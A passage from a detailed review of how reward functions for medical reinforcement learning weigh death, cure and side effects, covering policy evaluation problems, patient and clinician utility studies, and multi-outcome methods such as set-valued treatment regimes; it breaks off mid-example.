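In an exact calculation, subtracting a prediction made before treatment can't change the gain, because each patient's prediction is the same under either policy and so changes both policies' values by the same amount. The final rewards in the two one-year rows differ only in whether they subtract each patient's prediction or the whole group's average score, so the true gain should be the same in both rows. The fall from +0.0133 to −0.0004 therefore points to errors in learning or evaluation.

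One likely source is that the prediction model used 743 features while the treatment program used only 421, so the subtraction may have adjusted for signs of severity that weren't among the program's inputs. Rhee argues that theorems about harmless changes to a reward don't apply when the reward is confounded. That is a fair warning about estimates from records, but it doesn't show that either reward better reflects what patients want.

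The three-month comparison is harder to interpret because the corrected reward also omits the extra 0.3 for death and the 0.1 bonus for a good recovery. Removing these terms may account for some of the fall from +0.0069 to +0.0033.

The study has a single author, who works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul, and it uses a single registry. Rhee lists several further limits:

- The hospitals already follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for improvement.
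- Of the patient features, 98.3% don't change between the two decisions, so this is barely a sequential problem.
- Patients with no three-month score, whom the study excludes, had more severe strokes.
- The prediction model may remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect along with the prognosis.
- Disability at three months is a weak measure of drugs whose main purpose is to prevent another stroke.

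The p-values also come from 15 estimates that share many of the same patients, so they are probably too small. After the correction, a simpler method without reinforcement learning still showed a statistically significant benefit from statins, about 0.05 points on the Rankin scale.

None of the 14 reward functions stands out as the right one. In an earlier, larger group of patients, the estimated gain was +0.0042 for a reward that combined several outcomes, −0.0020 for one that used utility weights for each level of disability, and −0.0140 for one based only on whether the patient was independent. All three intervals include zero, and the three numbers are on different scales.

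### Random treatment as a test of the evaluation

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran 17,550 evaluations of sepsis policies on the MIMIC-III database. They compared ten policies using nine evaluation measures, three reward functions and 13 groups of patients. Some policies were deliberately naive, such as picking doses at random, giving no drug or always giving the maximum dose. The apparent performance of the learning algorithms varied considerably with the measure and the reward, and random dosing sometimes scored higher than reinforcement learning.

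A random policy is a useful test of an evaluation because nobody would treat sepsis at random. If the policy appears to beat doctors, the evaluation is probably wrong. A study that compares its new policy only with doctors' estimated results can miss this error.

Published gains are also hard to compare because studies use different estimators. For example, Raghu and colleagues used a *doubly robust* method, which starts with a model's predictions and corrects them with reweighted records.

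Two of the three reward functions were the ±100 for survival or death and the formula of Raghu and colleagues. The third subtracts a patient's early warning score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, at every four-hour step, plus 1 point for a death. Luo and colleagues say this removes the need to tune weights, but it still weighs illness against death. If a patient's rescaled score stays at 0.25, four steps subtract as much as a death. Over 72 hours the patient loses 4.5 points, so without discounting, surviving after three days of illness at that level scores lower than dying immediately.

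### What has reached patients

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues reviewed the intensive care research published up to March 2022. All 36 papers they included reported that the learned policy outperformed clinicians, and every comparison used past records. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high in every paper, mainly because of how researchers had evaluated the policies, and found no study that demonstrated better outcomes for patients.

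Thirty-six successes out of 36 are a reason to be more suspicious of the evaluation method. Some of these policies may well be better than current practice, but a method that almost never produces a negative result can't show which ones.

A more recent count by Frost and colleagues covers the rest of medicine as well. It includes 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from existing data. Forty-five relied solely on past records, two used a simulator, and three tested their programs prospectively in people. Those three were a proof-of-concept trial on blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, a feasibility pilot on incontinence after prostate surgery, and a study of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

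A 2025 study in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou and colleagues, on when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock, is among the studies in this count that used only past records. It can suggest a rule for starting the drug, but finding out whether the rule saves lives would take a trial.

Some programs learn while they treat people, so they don't depend on old records. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, cites one that researchers deployed in an oral health trial. Yunfan Zhao describes related work on phone messages that encourage physical activity. Micro-randomized trials of such messages randomize each participant many times, such as whenever the phone could send a prompt. These trials provide strong evidence of a prompt's effect, but the outcome is often a short-term change in behaviour, and they don't involve weighing a cure against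 a risk of death.

Neither review describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to policies trained with different rewards.

### Reward sensitivity as a main result

Yunfan Zhao's *Evidence Ladder*, from September 2026, sorts evidence for a learned policy into six rungs. Researchers first justify the states, treatments and rewards, then check whether the data can support the comparison, and then estimate the policy's value. The fourth rung is stress testing, the fifth is a prospective study, and the last is monitoring after the policy enters routine use.

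The reward matters on at least two of these rungs. On the first, researchers should record who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. On the fourth, they should change the weights and see what happens to the policy. Zhao wants this test to be a primary analysis because the weights are partly value judgments. Researchers should report the range of conditions under which a policy remains acceptable, not just the setting in which it performs best.

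Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" for each study. It would list every part of the reward with its size and timing, name the people who helped choose it, and include at least one analysis with different weights or time horizons. Researchers would also report the policies they rejected. If people disagree about a trade-off, the card would show each outcome separately for several policies instead of one weighted total.

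Evidence cards, which Zhao proposes in a narrative review, would supply much of what is missing from the studies in this report. Sepsis researchers could state in advance that they will test penalties for death from −50 to −200 while keeping the other reward terms fixed, train ten times at each value, and report how many patients' recommended doses change. However, Zhao doesn't test whether evidence cards lead to better policies. A single extra analysis could also miss the reward value at which recommended treatment changes, especially if researchers choose the range themselves.

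### What a perfect trial would leave open

A trial could compare two reward functions directly by randomly assigning patients to the policies those functions produce, but including every patient would be wasteful. Suppose the policies disagree about one patient in ten, and for those patients the choice is between the aggressive and mild cancer treatments, with death rates of 10% and 4%. Across all patients, the death rates would differ by only 0.6 percentage points. If overall mortality is about 7%, the trial would need roughly 28,000 patients per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. Randomizing only the patients about whom the policies disagree would require about 280 per group.

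Such a trial could expose a bad reward function. If one policy led to fewer cures and more deaths than another, no reward for cure and penalty for death, whatever their sizes, could justify it. A trial could also show that a proxy fails, for example if a policy improved organ failure scores while more patients died. It would also replace simulated or estimated risks with measured ones, and so correct the exchange rate between outcomes at which the preferred treatment changes.

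But the trial's designers also have to choose a main outcome, which raises the original problem again. The mild treatment does better on survival and the aggressive one on cure, and a score combining the two would need weights.

Suppose the trial is large enough to confirm beyond doubt that the aggressive treatment produces about 3.3 extra cures for each extra death. A patient who would accept the added risk for three cures per death should choose the aggressive treatment, and one who would want at least four should choose the mild one. Enrolling more patients would make the 3.3 more precise, but it wouldn't show which of these views a particular patient holds.

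## What patients and clinicians say about death, cure and side effects

Health economists have spent decades asking people how bad an illness is compared with death. They usually put the answers on a scale where immediate death is 0 and full health is 1, and call each value a *utility*. A utility can serve directly as a reward weight.

### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

In a *standard gamble*, an interviewer describes a condition, such as living with a slow-growing cancer, and asks the patient to choose between staying in that condition for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or immediate death. The interviewer changes the odds until the patient finds the two options equally good. Suppose this happens at an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. With full health set at 1 and death at 0, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so living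 with the cancer has a utility of 0.8.

This answer determines how much a death counts relative to a cure in the earlier cancer example. Compared with living with the cancer, a cure gains 0.2 and a death loses 0.8, so a death counts as much as four cures. Subtracting 0.8 from each outcome's value and multiplying by 75 gives 0 for living with the cancer, +15 for a cure and −60 for a death. A researcher who picks those scores therefore assumes that patients would accept up to a 20% risk of immediate death for an 80% chance of cure.

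In the *time trade-off*, the patient weighs length of life instead of risk, comparing 10 years with the cancer to a shorter time in full health, with death at the end of both. If 7 healthy years seem just as good, then 10 × utility = 7 × 1, and the utility is 0.7. One death then counts as much as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, cures.

The difference between a utility of 0.8 and one of 0.7 is enough to change the preferred treatment. The aggressive treatment in the earlier example produces 3.3 extra cures per extra death, which is enough for someone who wants at least 2.3 but not for someone who wants at least four. The preferred treatment changes at a utility of 0.77. Standard gambles tend to give higher values than time trade-offs for the same condition, because many people dislike risking immediate death.

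The standard gamble fits a terminal reward better, since a program choosing between cancer treatments is also choosing between gambles in which death is one possible result. The time trade-off fits a reward for each month of life, where a month with the cancer earns 0.7 and a healthy month earns 1. But 0.7 is the right value only if the patient cares equally about early and late years. If each year matters 5% less to the patient than the one before, the same answer implies a utility of 0.75. If a researcher discounts rewards at that rate but keeps the weight at 0.7, the reward function no longer matches the patient's answer.

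Some people would rather die than live in certain conditions. For these conditions, the interviewer makes immediate death the certain option, and the gamble leads to either full health or the condition. A patient who finds the two options equally good at a 20% chance of full health gives the condition a utility of −0.25, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0, the utility of death.

### How small a benefit makes chemotherapy worthwhile

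Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990), in *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, described two imaginary courses of treatment, one with severe side effects and one with mild ones, to 100 people with newly diagnosed cancer at a London hospital. They put the same questions to 100 matched people without cancer, 148 cancer specialists, 790 general practitioners and 303 cancer nurses. Everyone gave the smallest benefit that would make each treatment worthwhile. The medians for the treatment with severe side effects were:

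| Group | Chance of cure | Extra life | Chance of symptom relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1% | 12 months | 10% |
| People without cancer | 50% | 24 to 60 months | 75% |
| Doctors and nurses | 10% to 50% | 12 to 24 months | 50% to 75% |

If a 1% chance of cure is just enough to justify treatment, the side effects are a hundredth as bad as a cure is good. With a cure at +15, the penalty for side effects should be 0.15 points for the median patient and 7.5 points for the median person without cancer. In the simulated chemotherapy trial, the patient whose doses appear earlier lost 10 points to toxicity. Under the trial's reward formula, those side effects are worth it only if the chance of cure is above 67%, or above 17% if the program received the cure bonus in four separate months. Both thresholds are far above the chance of cure that most of the cancer patients required.

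The lowest answer on the form was a 1% chance of cure, and 53% of the patients were willing to have the severe treatment for that chance, compared with 19% of the people without cancer. Some might have accepted an even lower chance. Others may have meant that they would try anything, in which case they weren't weighing side effects against cure. The answers also don't measure how many cures would make up for a death.

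*Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch, 1998) found less enthusiasm among 81 patients. They considered a scenario in which someone with metastatic disease could expect to live four months without treatment. The median patient wanted at least 4.5 extra months to accept mild toxicity and 9 to accept severe toxicity. But several would have taken chemotherapy for one extra week, while others would have refused it even for 24 months.

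Only 22% of the patients chose chemotherapy over supportive care for a gain of three months, its likely benefit at the time, while 68% wanted it if it greatly reduced symptoms without prolonging life. A reward based only on survival time, as in the simulated lung cancer trial of Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, would favour chemotherapy for the three-month gain, although most of these patients declined it on those terms, and would give no credit for symptom relief.

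The weight that the nine-month answer implies for severe side effects depends on how long the patient imagined them lasting. If death counts as 0 and each month without treatment as 1, the untreated patient's four months are worth 4, and the 13 months with chemotherapy must be worth the same. If the side effects last all 13 months, each month is worth 4/13, or about 0.3. If they last only four months, each of those four is worth −1.25, because 4 × (−1.25) + 9 = 4. The same answer can therefore imply that a month of chemotherapy is somewhat unpleasant or much worse than death.

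### Conditions that patients rate as no better than death

For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin and three colleagues interviewed 180 inpatients at a Philadelphia hospital. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, all were at least 60 and had advanced cancer, a malignant blood disease, or severe heart or lung disease. The patients rated a series of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

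For each of these conditions, more than half of the patients chose "worse than death" or "neither better nor worse":

- bowel and bladder incontinence
- relying on a breathing machine to live
- being unable to get out of bed
- being confused all the time
- relying on a feeding tube
- needing care all the time

They didn't feel this way about every disability. Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* reports that most rated using a wheelchair as much better than death, and fewer than 5% rated it as worse.

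A reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death gives a patient who survives in any of these conditions the same score as one who recovers fully. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 patients will die unless doctors continue intensive treatment. With treatment, 10 recover to a utility of 0.9, 50 survive in a condition they would rate at −0.25, and 40 die. Continuing treatment is clearly better under the survival reward because it saves 60 lives, but its total utility is 10 × 0.9 − 50 × 0.25 = −3.5, which is worse than the total of 0 if all 100 die.

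Giving every patient that −0.25 would be a serious mistake. The ratings varied widely, and a policy trained with the negative weight would withhold life-saving treatment from people who want to live in the condition. Any single ranking of outcomes, including one that makes death the worst for everyone, is wrong for some patients. The five-point scale also can't show how far below zero a condition lies. The study doesn't suggest that patients would refuse temporary ventilation in intensive care, because a permanent need for a breathing machine is different from a week on one.

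*International Survey to Establish Prioritized Outcomes for Trials* (2020) had people rank outcomes of COVID-19 by repeatedly picking the most and least important from a list. Patients and their families scored death at 7.5 and respiratory failure at 6.6. Health professionals scored both at 9.0, and the public scored them at 8.3 and 8.2.

These scores measure how much people want a trial to report each outcome. They support including respiratory failure in a reward function, but they aren't reward weights, because raters didn't have to decide what they would give up to avoid an outcome. A professional who scores both respiratory failure and death at 9.0 wouldn't necessarily consider them equally bad.

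### Asking doctors to draw a curve

Early cancer trials often change the dose from one small group of patients to the next, so their designers need a rule for weighing response against toxicity before the trial starts. Thall and Cook (2004), in *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs*, get this rule from a physician in three steps:

1. The physician gives the lowest response rate that would be desirable if toxicity were impossible.
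2. The physician gives the highest toxicity rate that would be equally desirable if every patient without toxicity responded.
3. The physician gives a pair of rates in between that is as desirable as the other two.

A curve through these points joins all the pairs of rates that count as equally good. The program then takes the straight line from the ideal (100% response and no toxicity) through a dose's pair of rates, and compares how far along it the dose and the curve lie. A dose on the curve scores 0, and a dose half as far from the ideal as the curve scores 1.

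For a trial of clot-dissolving treatment in stroke, the physician gave these three pairs:

| Response | Toxicity |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 84% | 16% |

Toxicity meant symptomatic bleeding in the brain, another severe reaction to treatment, or death within 48 hours. Response meant restored blood flow without toxicity, so each patient had a response, toxicity or neither.

No set of reward weights can reproduce these answers, because a reward function has to trade responses against toxicity at the same rate throughout. Between the first two pairs, 10 extra responses offset 10 extra cases of toxicity, a rate of one for one. Between the last two, 29 extra responses offset 6 extra cases, or nearly five for each. The physician may have been inconsistent, but it is also reasonable to want to hold down a toxicity rate that is already high, much like a patient's limit on the risk of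 death. Thall and Cook report that physicians usually revise their points after seeing the curve.

The definition of toxicity contains a much larger value judgment, because it counts a patient who dies within 48 hours the same as one who survives a severe reaction. In the paper's other example, a drug for patients whose transplanted bone marrow attacks their organs, toxicity likewise includes both death and infections that antibiotics can't clear. The physicians were asked to compare toxicity with response, but the definitions already gave death and a survivable complication equal weight.

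Thall and Cook simulated the stroke trial 5,000 times for each set of assumptions about the drug, always with the same curve. A decade later, *Effective sample size for computing prior hyperparameters* (2014) described the design's performance as very sensitive to the curve's shape.

### A utility table for bladder cancer

Houede, Thall and colleagues (2010), in *Utility-Based Optimization of Combination Therapy Using Ordinal Toxicity and Efficacy*, asked clinicians to score each possible patient outcome. The scores were for a planned 48-patient trial of chemotherapy combined with a biological drug for advanced bladder cancer, with 12 possible dose pairs.

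They contacted 15 French oncologists, and eight agreed to score ten outcomes from 0 to 100. The researchers used the *Delphi method*, in which each person sees the group's earlier answers, usually without names, and can revise their own. The eight reached a consensus after two rounds:

| Severe toxicity | Cancer progresses | Cancer stable | Tumour responds | Response can't be assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
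| None | 25 | 76 | 100 | – |
| Resolved within two weeks | 10 | 60 | 82 | – |
| Not resolved within two weeks | 2 | 40 | 52 | 0 |

Unresolved toxicity lowers the score by 48 points when the tumour responds but by 23 when the cancer progresses. A formula that adds separate scores for toxicity and tumour size, like the one in the simulated chemotherapy trial, can't match this table. The table also can't be used to set a weight for death, because it has no entry for death.

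To test how much the numbers matter, Houede and colleagues repeated their simulations with two other tables. One contained Houede's own utilities, and the other was a hypothetical table that put more value on tumour response. The three tables even rank some outcomes in different orders. The consensus table scores a response with severe but temporary toxicity above stable disease with no toxicity (82 to 76), while Houede's own table scores the stable disease higher (90 to 80).

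The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials for each table in each of five scenarios. They measured how close the chosen dose pair came to the best one, where 0 means the worst available pair and 1 the best:

| Scenario | Consensus | Houede's own | More value on response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the lead physician expected | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 2. Middle doses best | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 3. Less toxicity, drugs help each other | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
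| 4. Drugs work against each other | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 5. Every dose too toxic | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Houede and colleagues conclude that the results are quite sensitive to the utilities. They welcome this, because choosing doses by utilities would be pointless if the utilities made no difference. But the measure is defined using the same utilities that guided the trial. It shows how well the design finds the best dose according to each table, and it can change even when the best dose doesn't.

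In the first scenario, the same dose pair (the highest biological dose with the middle chemotherapy dose) has the highest average utility under all three tables, at about 67, 63 and 59. These averages combine each table with the paper's expected rates of toxicity and response for each dose pair, treating toxicity and response as independent.

The last scenario is clearer evidence that the weights matter. The chance of unresolved severe toxicity was at least 60% at every dose, and the trial was supposed to stop if the risk was likely to be above 33% at all of them. With the consensus table, 85% of simulated trials stopped without recommending a dose. With the table that favoured response, only 61% did, and the other 39% recommended a dangerously toxic dose. The stopping rule was the same, but the utilities changed which doses patients received and therefore the toxicity data the trial collected.

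More recent designs often use a simpler table, in which response and toxicity are each either present or absent. Response without toxicity gets 100, toxicity without response gets 0, and experts supply values in between for the other two outcomes. *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* (2025) describes one such design, BOIN12, which needs these values to find the dose that best balances response and toxicity.

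*Phase I/II Design for Selecting Subgroup‐Specific Optimal Biological Doses for Prespecified Subgroups* (2024) recommends that clinicians agree on the utilities or that researchers test other values. It adds that slight variations are unlikely to change the conclusions much if the outcomes stay in the same order. That holds only when the doses' scores aren't close. For example, if response without toxicity is worth 100 and toxicity without response is worth 0, the values for both events and for neither can decide which dose is chosen. Say one dose has a 30% response rate and 10% toxicity, another has 55% and 40%, and response and toxicity are independent. With 60 for both events and 40 for neither, the second dose scores higher, 57 to 54. With 51 and 49, the outcomes are in the same order, but the first dose scores higher, 59.4 to 57.5.

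### How far to trust the answers

People's answers depend on how an interviewer presents the question. *Does context matter?* (2025) asked people in three countries to compare health states described by a standard questionnaire, EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. Some respondents saw the descriptions alone. Others were told to imagine having three months to live with limited support. The share of health states that came out worse than death at least doubled:

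| Country | No context | Three months to live, limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |

People may still have answered carefully, because being bedridden for the last three months of life, with little help, is a different prospect from being bedridden for an unstated time. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't take a weight from a survey that lacks this context and use it for dying patients.

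Rubin gives other reasons for caution in *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a health economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Asking about one problem at a time makes people focus on it and overlook the rest of their lives. Most of the patients weren't living in the conditions they rated, and people are bad at predicting how they will feel. They may adapt to something they once thought intolerable. Rubin still thinks the answers deserve attention because so many seriously ill people gave them.

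*Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* argues that someone who calls the permanent loss of cognitive capacities worse than death may be expressing horror at the condition, without meaning that a person in it should be allowed to die. A standard gamble avoids some of this ambiguity because people say what they would choose, although the choice is still imaginary.

The gap between 1% and 50% in the study by Slevin and colleagues suggests that a cancer diagnosis changes what people will accept, though the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they became ill. Fifty of the patients filled in the questionnaire again three months after starting treatment, and their answers hadn't changed significantly.

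People may also treat losses differently from gains. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2026) build this into a dose-finding design in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*. They set an intermediate outcome as a reference point and let clinicians' attitudes to risk differ above and below it. The design performed well in their simulations, but even if it fits clinicians' judgments better, it's unclear whether a policy should copy those judgments. If a doctor would reject a gamble described as a possible loss but accept the same gamble described as a possible gain, one of those choices may be a mistake.

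These are good reasons to distrust a utility of exactly 0.80, but not to prefer a number that a researcher chose without asking anyone, because that number also depends on how the researcher pictured death and side effects. Interviewers can publish their questions, and others can repeat them with different wording. Researchers can then train a policy across the range of answers. In the cancer example, every answer between 0.80 and 0.90 favours the mild treatment, but between 0.70 and 0.80 the favoured treatment depends on the answer.

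### Whose values should count

Patients are the obvious people to set the reward values, because they have to live with the outcome. In the study by Slevin and colleagues, doctors typically wanted at least ten times the chance of cure that patients did before accepting treatment, so a policy trained on doctors' answers could withhold treatment that many patients would choose. Patients also know from experience some things about their illness that other people have to imagine.

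Newly diagnosed patients may be too frightened or hopeful to judge well, and a patient who asks for intensive treatment with a 1% chance of cure may not know what the side effects are like. This is a reason to give patients better information, including accounts from people who have had the treatment, and ask again, rather than to replace their values with someone else's.

Dose-finding trials ask clinicians to score outcomes because they have seen many patients go through treatment and can understand complicated combinations of outcomes. Clinicians are also much easier to recruit than patients before a trial begins. Their experience makes them good judges of what a side effect is like and how long it lasts, but it gives them no special authority to decide how much of it a patient should accept for a chance of cure. Clinical judgment can also produce different sets of numbers, as the difference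 between Houede's table and the consensus shows.

Using the public's utilities is easiest to justify when a decision affects people other than the patient. A health service that spends more on one treatment has less for everyone else, and the people who pay for the service are also its future patients. For this reason, health economists often use the public's utilities to compare treatments. However, healthy people may rate a disability as worse than those who live with it do, and so undervalue treatments that extend disabled people's lives. The utilities also depend on which population researchers survey, as the difference between Ireland and Australia shows.

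Whose values to use depends partly on the decision being made. Public values may suit a decision about whether a hospital should buy more ventilators, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person should have chemotherapy. Most of the programs in this report recommend treatment for individual patients, so the patient's own values should count most.

A single set of weights can't respect every patient's values, even if it comes entirely from patients. In the lung cancer study, 22% of patients would have wanted chemotherapy for a three-month gain and 78% would not, so a policy of treating all of them or none of them would have gone against some patients' wishes. *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities in phase I-II clinical trials* proposes different utilities for groups of patients with different prognoses. This would help where prognosis affects what patients want, but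 two people with the same prognosis can still want opposite things.

Many intensive care patients are unconscious or too ill to say what they would want. Some have recorded their wishes or told their families, and doctors can use that information. For the rest, a program has to rely on other people's preferences, and an average of those could be badly wrong for a particular patient. A hospital can at least have the program flag cases where the recommended treatment depends on how the patient would feel about surviving with a severe disability, so that the uncertainty isn't hidden in a reward weight.

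## Methods that keep the outcomes separate

If patients disagree about how bad a side effect is, a program can work out the best treatment for every possible weight and let each patient choose the weight. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy showed how to do this for two outcomes in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (2010). In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), they extended the method to three outcomes and tried it on data from a schizophrenia trial. They call the method *inverse preference elicitation* because it starts with the treatments and finds the preferences that fit each one.

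### The best treatment for every weight

With two outcomes, a single weight δ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

score = (1 − δ) × first outcome + δ × second outcome

Both papers illustrate the method with four treatments and two unnamed outcomes. If the outcomes are symptom relief and freedom from side effects, each on a scale from 0 to 100, the example looks like this:

| Treatment | Symptom relief | Freedom from side effects | Best when δ is |
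|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | Below 0.43 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| C | 20 | 70 | Above 0.75 |
| D | 30 | 40 | Never |

When δ is 0, only symptom relief counts, and A scores highest, at 80 points. As δ rises, A's score falls and B's rises slowly. They tie at δ = 0.43, where 80 − 60δ = 50 + 10δ. B and C tie at δ = 0.75. D is never best, because B does better on both outcomes.

Few patients could say whether their δ is 0.4 or 0.5, but each boundary can also be expressed as an exchange rate between relief and side effects. Moving from A to B gives up 30 points of relief for 40 points on side effects, or 0.75 points of relief for each point gained. Moving from B to C gives up 3 points of relief for each point gained. A doctor could suggest B to a patient willing to give up at least 0.75 points of relief, but no more than 3, to gain one point on side effects. A poster by Lizotte, Bowling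 and Murphy, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, includes advice to patients in much the same form. For a patient close to a boundary, two treatments are about equally good, so the choice can depend on cost or the dosing schedule.

A series of treatment decisions is harder, because the value of the first treatment depends on which treatment comes next, and that depends on the weight δ. The program works backwards from the last decision. Suppose the first treatment leaves half the patients in a state where the best next treatment changes at δ = 0.43 and 0.75, and the other half in a state where it changes at 0.6. The value of the first treatment, plotted against δ, is then a series of straight segments that meet at those three weights. The program only has to calculate the value at those weights and at the two ends, because these points determine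 it for every other δ.

In theory, the number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Lizotte and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of trial data, each with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions. The value of a first treatment typically had about 3,160 bends, far below the theoretical limit of about 15 million, and took less than seven seconds to compute.

A simpler approach is to pick several weights and train a policy for each. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) does this for antibiotics, with a weight of ω on choosing a drug that works against the patient's infection and 1 − ω on avoiding second-line drugs. If a first-line drug has a 70% chance of working and a second-line drug has a 95% chance, the second-line drug scores higher once ω exceeds 0.8. The data include each infection's susceptibility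 to every drug, so researchers can see which untried drugs would have worked, but few other treatment decisions have such complete records.

A researcher who tries only a few weights can miss a treatment. If the side-effect scores in the table are multiplied by 50, B is best only when δ is between about 0.015 and 0.057, so a search in steps of 0.1 never finds it. Lizotte and colleagues show the same problem with one of the schizophrenia drugs. Their exact method still finds every treatment and keeps them in the right order. But on a chart of these results, C would take up 94% of the width, which could make a preference for A or B look unusual.

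### What the schizophrenia trial showed

CATIE was an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random. They could later switch to another, and the choice of second drug depended on whether the first had failed to control symptoms or had caused intolerable side effects. Lizotte and colleagues first compared symptoms with body mass index, since many of these drugs cause weight gain:

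| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only weight counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second drug, after poor symptom control | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine | None |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine (risperidone if symptoms are milder) | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

The researchers treated the three drugs in the second row as a single option because they had little data on these patients. Clozapine was the better choice for them unless they cared a great deal about weight. This is useful because clozapine is much more toxic than the others, and doctors usually keep it as a last resort. However, the analysis counts its toxicity only to the extent that it affects symptoms or weight.

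Adding quality of life as a third outcome changed little for patients with average symptoms. For a given weight on body mass index, the best drug usually stayed the same however the remaining weight was split between symptoms and quality of life, probably because the two improve together. But each of the first drugs was now best for at least some patients under some set of weights, including perphenazine and quetiapine, which had never been best when only symptoms and body mass index were counted.

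Lizotte and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such results to decide which drugs to stock. A hospital that dropped perphenazine and quetiapine after the two-outcome analysis would have acted too soon. The researchers also didn't correct for missing data or calculate the uncertainty in their results, so some drugs may be on the wrong side of a boundary by chance.

The scales still involve value judgments. The researchers converted every outcome into a percentile, so δ = 0.5 means one percentile of symptoms is worth one percentile of body mass index. A percentile is a small change in weight in the middle of the range, where many patients have similar weights, but a large one among the heaviest patients. The method also assumes that each patient trades the outcomes at a constant rate and keeps the same δ throughout treatment. It therefore can't find a treatment that no weighted sum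 would choose, like the intermediate cancer treatment in the theory section.

### Recommending more than one treatment

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, avoid setting exchange rates between outcomes. For each outcome, they ask clinicians for the smallest difference that would justify changing treatment if everything else stayed equal. Given two drugs, their method recommends only one if that drug is better by at least this difference on one outcome and not worse by the corresponding difference on the other. Otherwise it offers both as options and leaves the choice to the patient and doctor.

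Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 10 points on a symptom scale and 3 kg of weight. These invented patients are choosing between drug A, which is better for symptoms, and drug B:

| Patient | A's advantage on symptoms | Extra weight gain with A | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 1 kg | A |
| 2 | 12 points | 4 kg | A or B |
| 3 | 4 points | 1 kg | A or B |
| 4 | 40 points | 3 kg | A or B |

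Patients 2 and 3 get the same recommendation, but patient 2 faces a conflict between symptoms and weight, while for patient 3 the choice of drug hardly matters. Laber and colleagues count these situations separately in their simulations, and a program used in a clinic should do so too.

It is easier to ask people for thresholds than for an exchange rate, but thresholds still involve trade-offs. Nearly everyone in patient 4's position would choose A, yet the rule doesn't single out A because it ignores how far a difference exceeds the threshold. Patient 1 might prefer worse symptoms to gaining even 1 kg, but the program doesn't offer B, so whoever set the thresholds has already made that choice for the patient.

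With two decisions in a row, the value of the first drug depends on which drug the patient and doctor later choose from the recommended set. If 30 patients in the data have two options at the second decision, there are about a billion (2³⁰) combinations of choices. Laber and colleagues express the search over these combinations as a mixed integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

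Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use a single reward, such as survival, and note that many treatments may be nearly equivalent on it. Their algorithm learns from one treatment step at a time, much like Q-learning, but keeps a set of treatments with similar returns instead of only the best one. Clinicians and patients can then choose from the set using information the reward leaves out, such as side effects. Tang and colleagues prove guarantees for the algorithm and report that it found meaningful near-equivalent treatments in simulated problems and a real clinical task.

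This works well when the missing outcome justifies at most a small loss of survival. It excludes a much gentler treatment that lowers the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, unless the margin is that wide. Small losses also add up, so a margin that looks harmless for one dose may be too wide for a whole stay in intensive care. If the best treatment gives an 80% chance of survival, and a clinician chooses an option 1% below the best at each of 18 steps, survival could fall to about 67% (0.80 × 0.99¹⁸).

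### Survival first, then everything else

A *priority ordering*, or lexicographic ordering, compares treatments on the most important outcome and uses the others only to break ties. If survival comes first, no reduction in nausea can make up for a lower chance of survival, so nobody has to decide how much nausea is as bad as a death. One example is the criterion by Kolobov and colleagues, which ranks policies by their chance of reaching a goal and breaks ties by choosing the lowest cost.

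Estimates from data are almost never exactly tied. If one treatment has an estimated survival of 90.00% and another 89.99%, a strict ordering chooses the first, even if patients feel much worse on it. A *tolerance* solves this by treating small differences as ties. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) includes a tolerance in its model and notes that with a tolerance of zero, a two-level ordering reduces to a single reward.

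A tolerance can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose differences in survival below 1 percentage point count as ties, and three treatments have these results:

| Treatment | Survival | Patients with severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90.0% | 40% |
| Y | 89.2% | 30% |
| Z | 88.4% | 20% |

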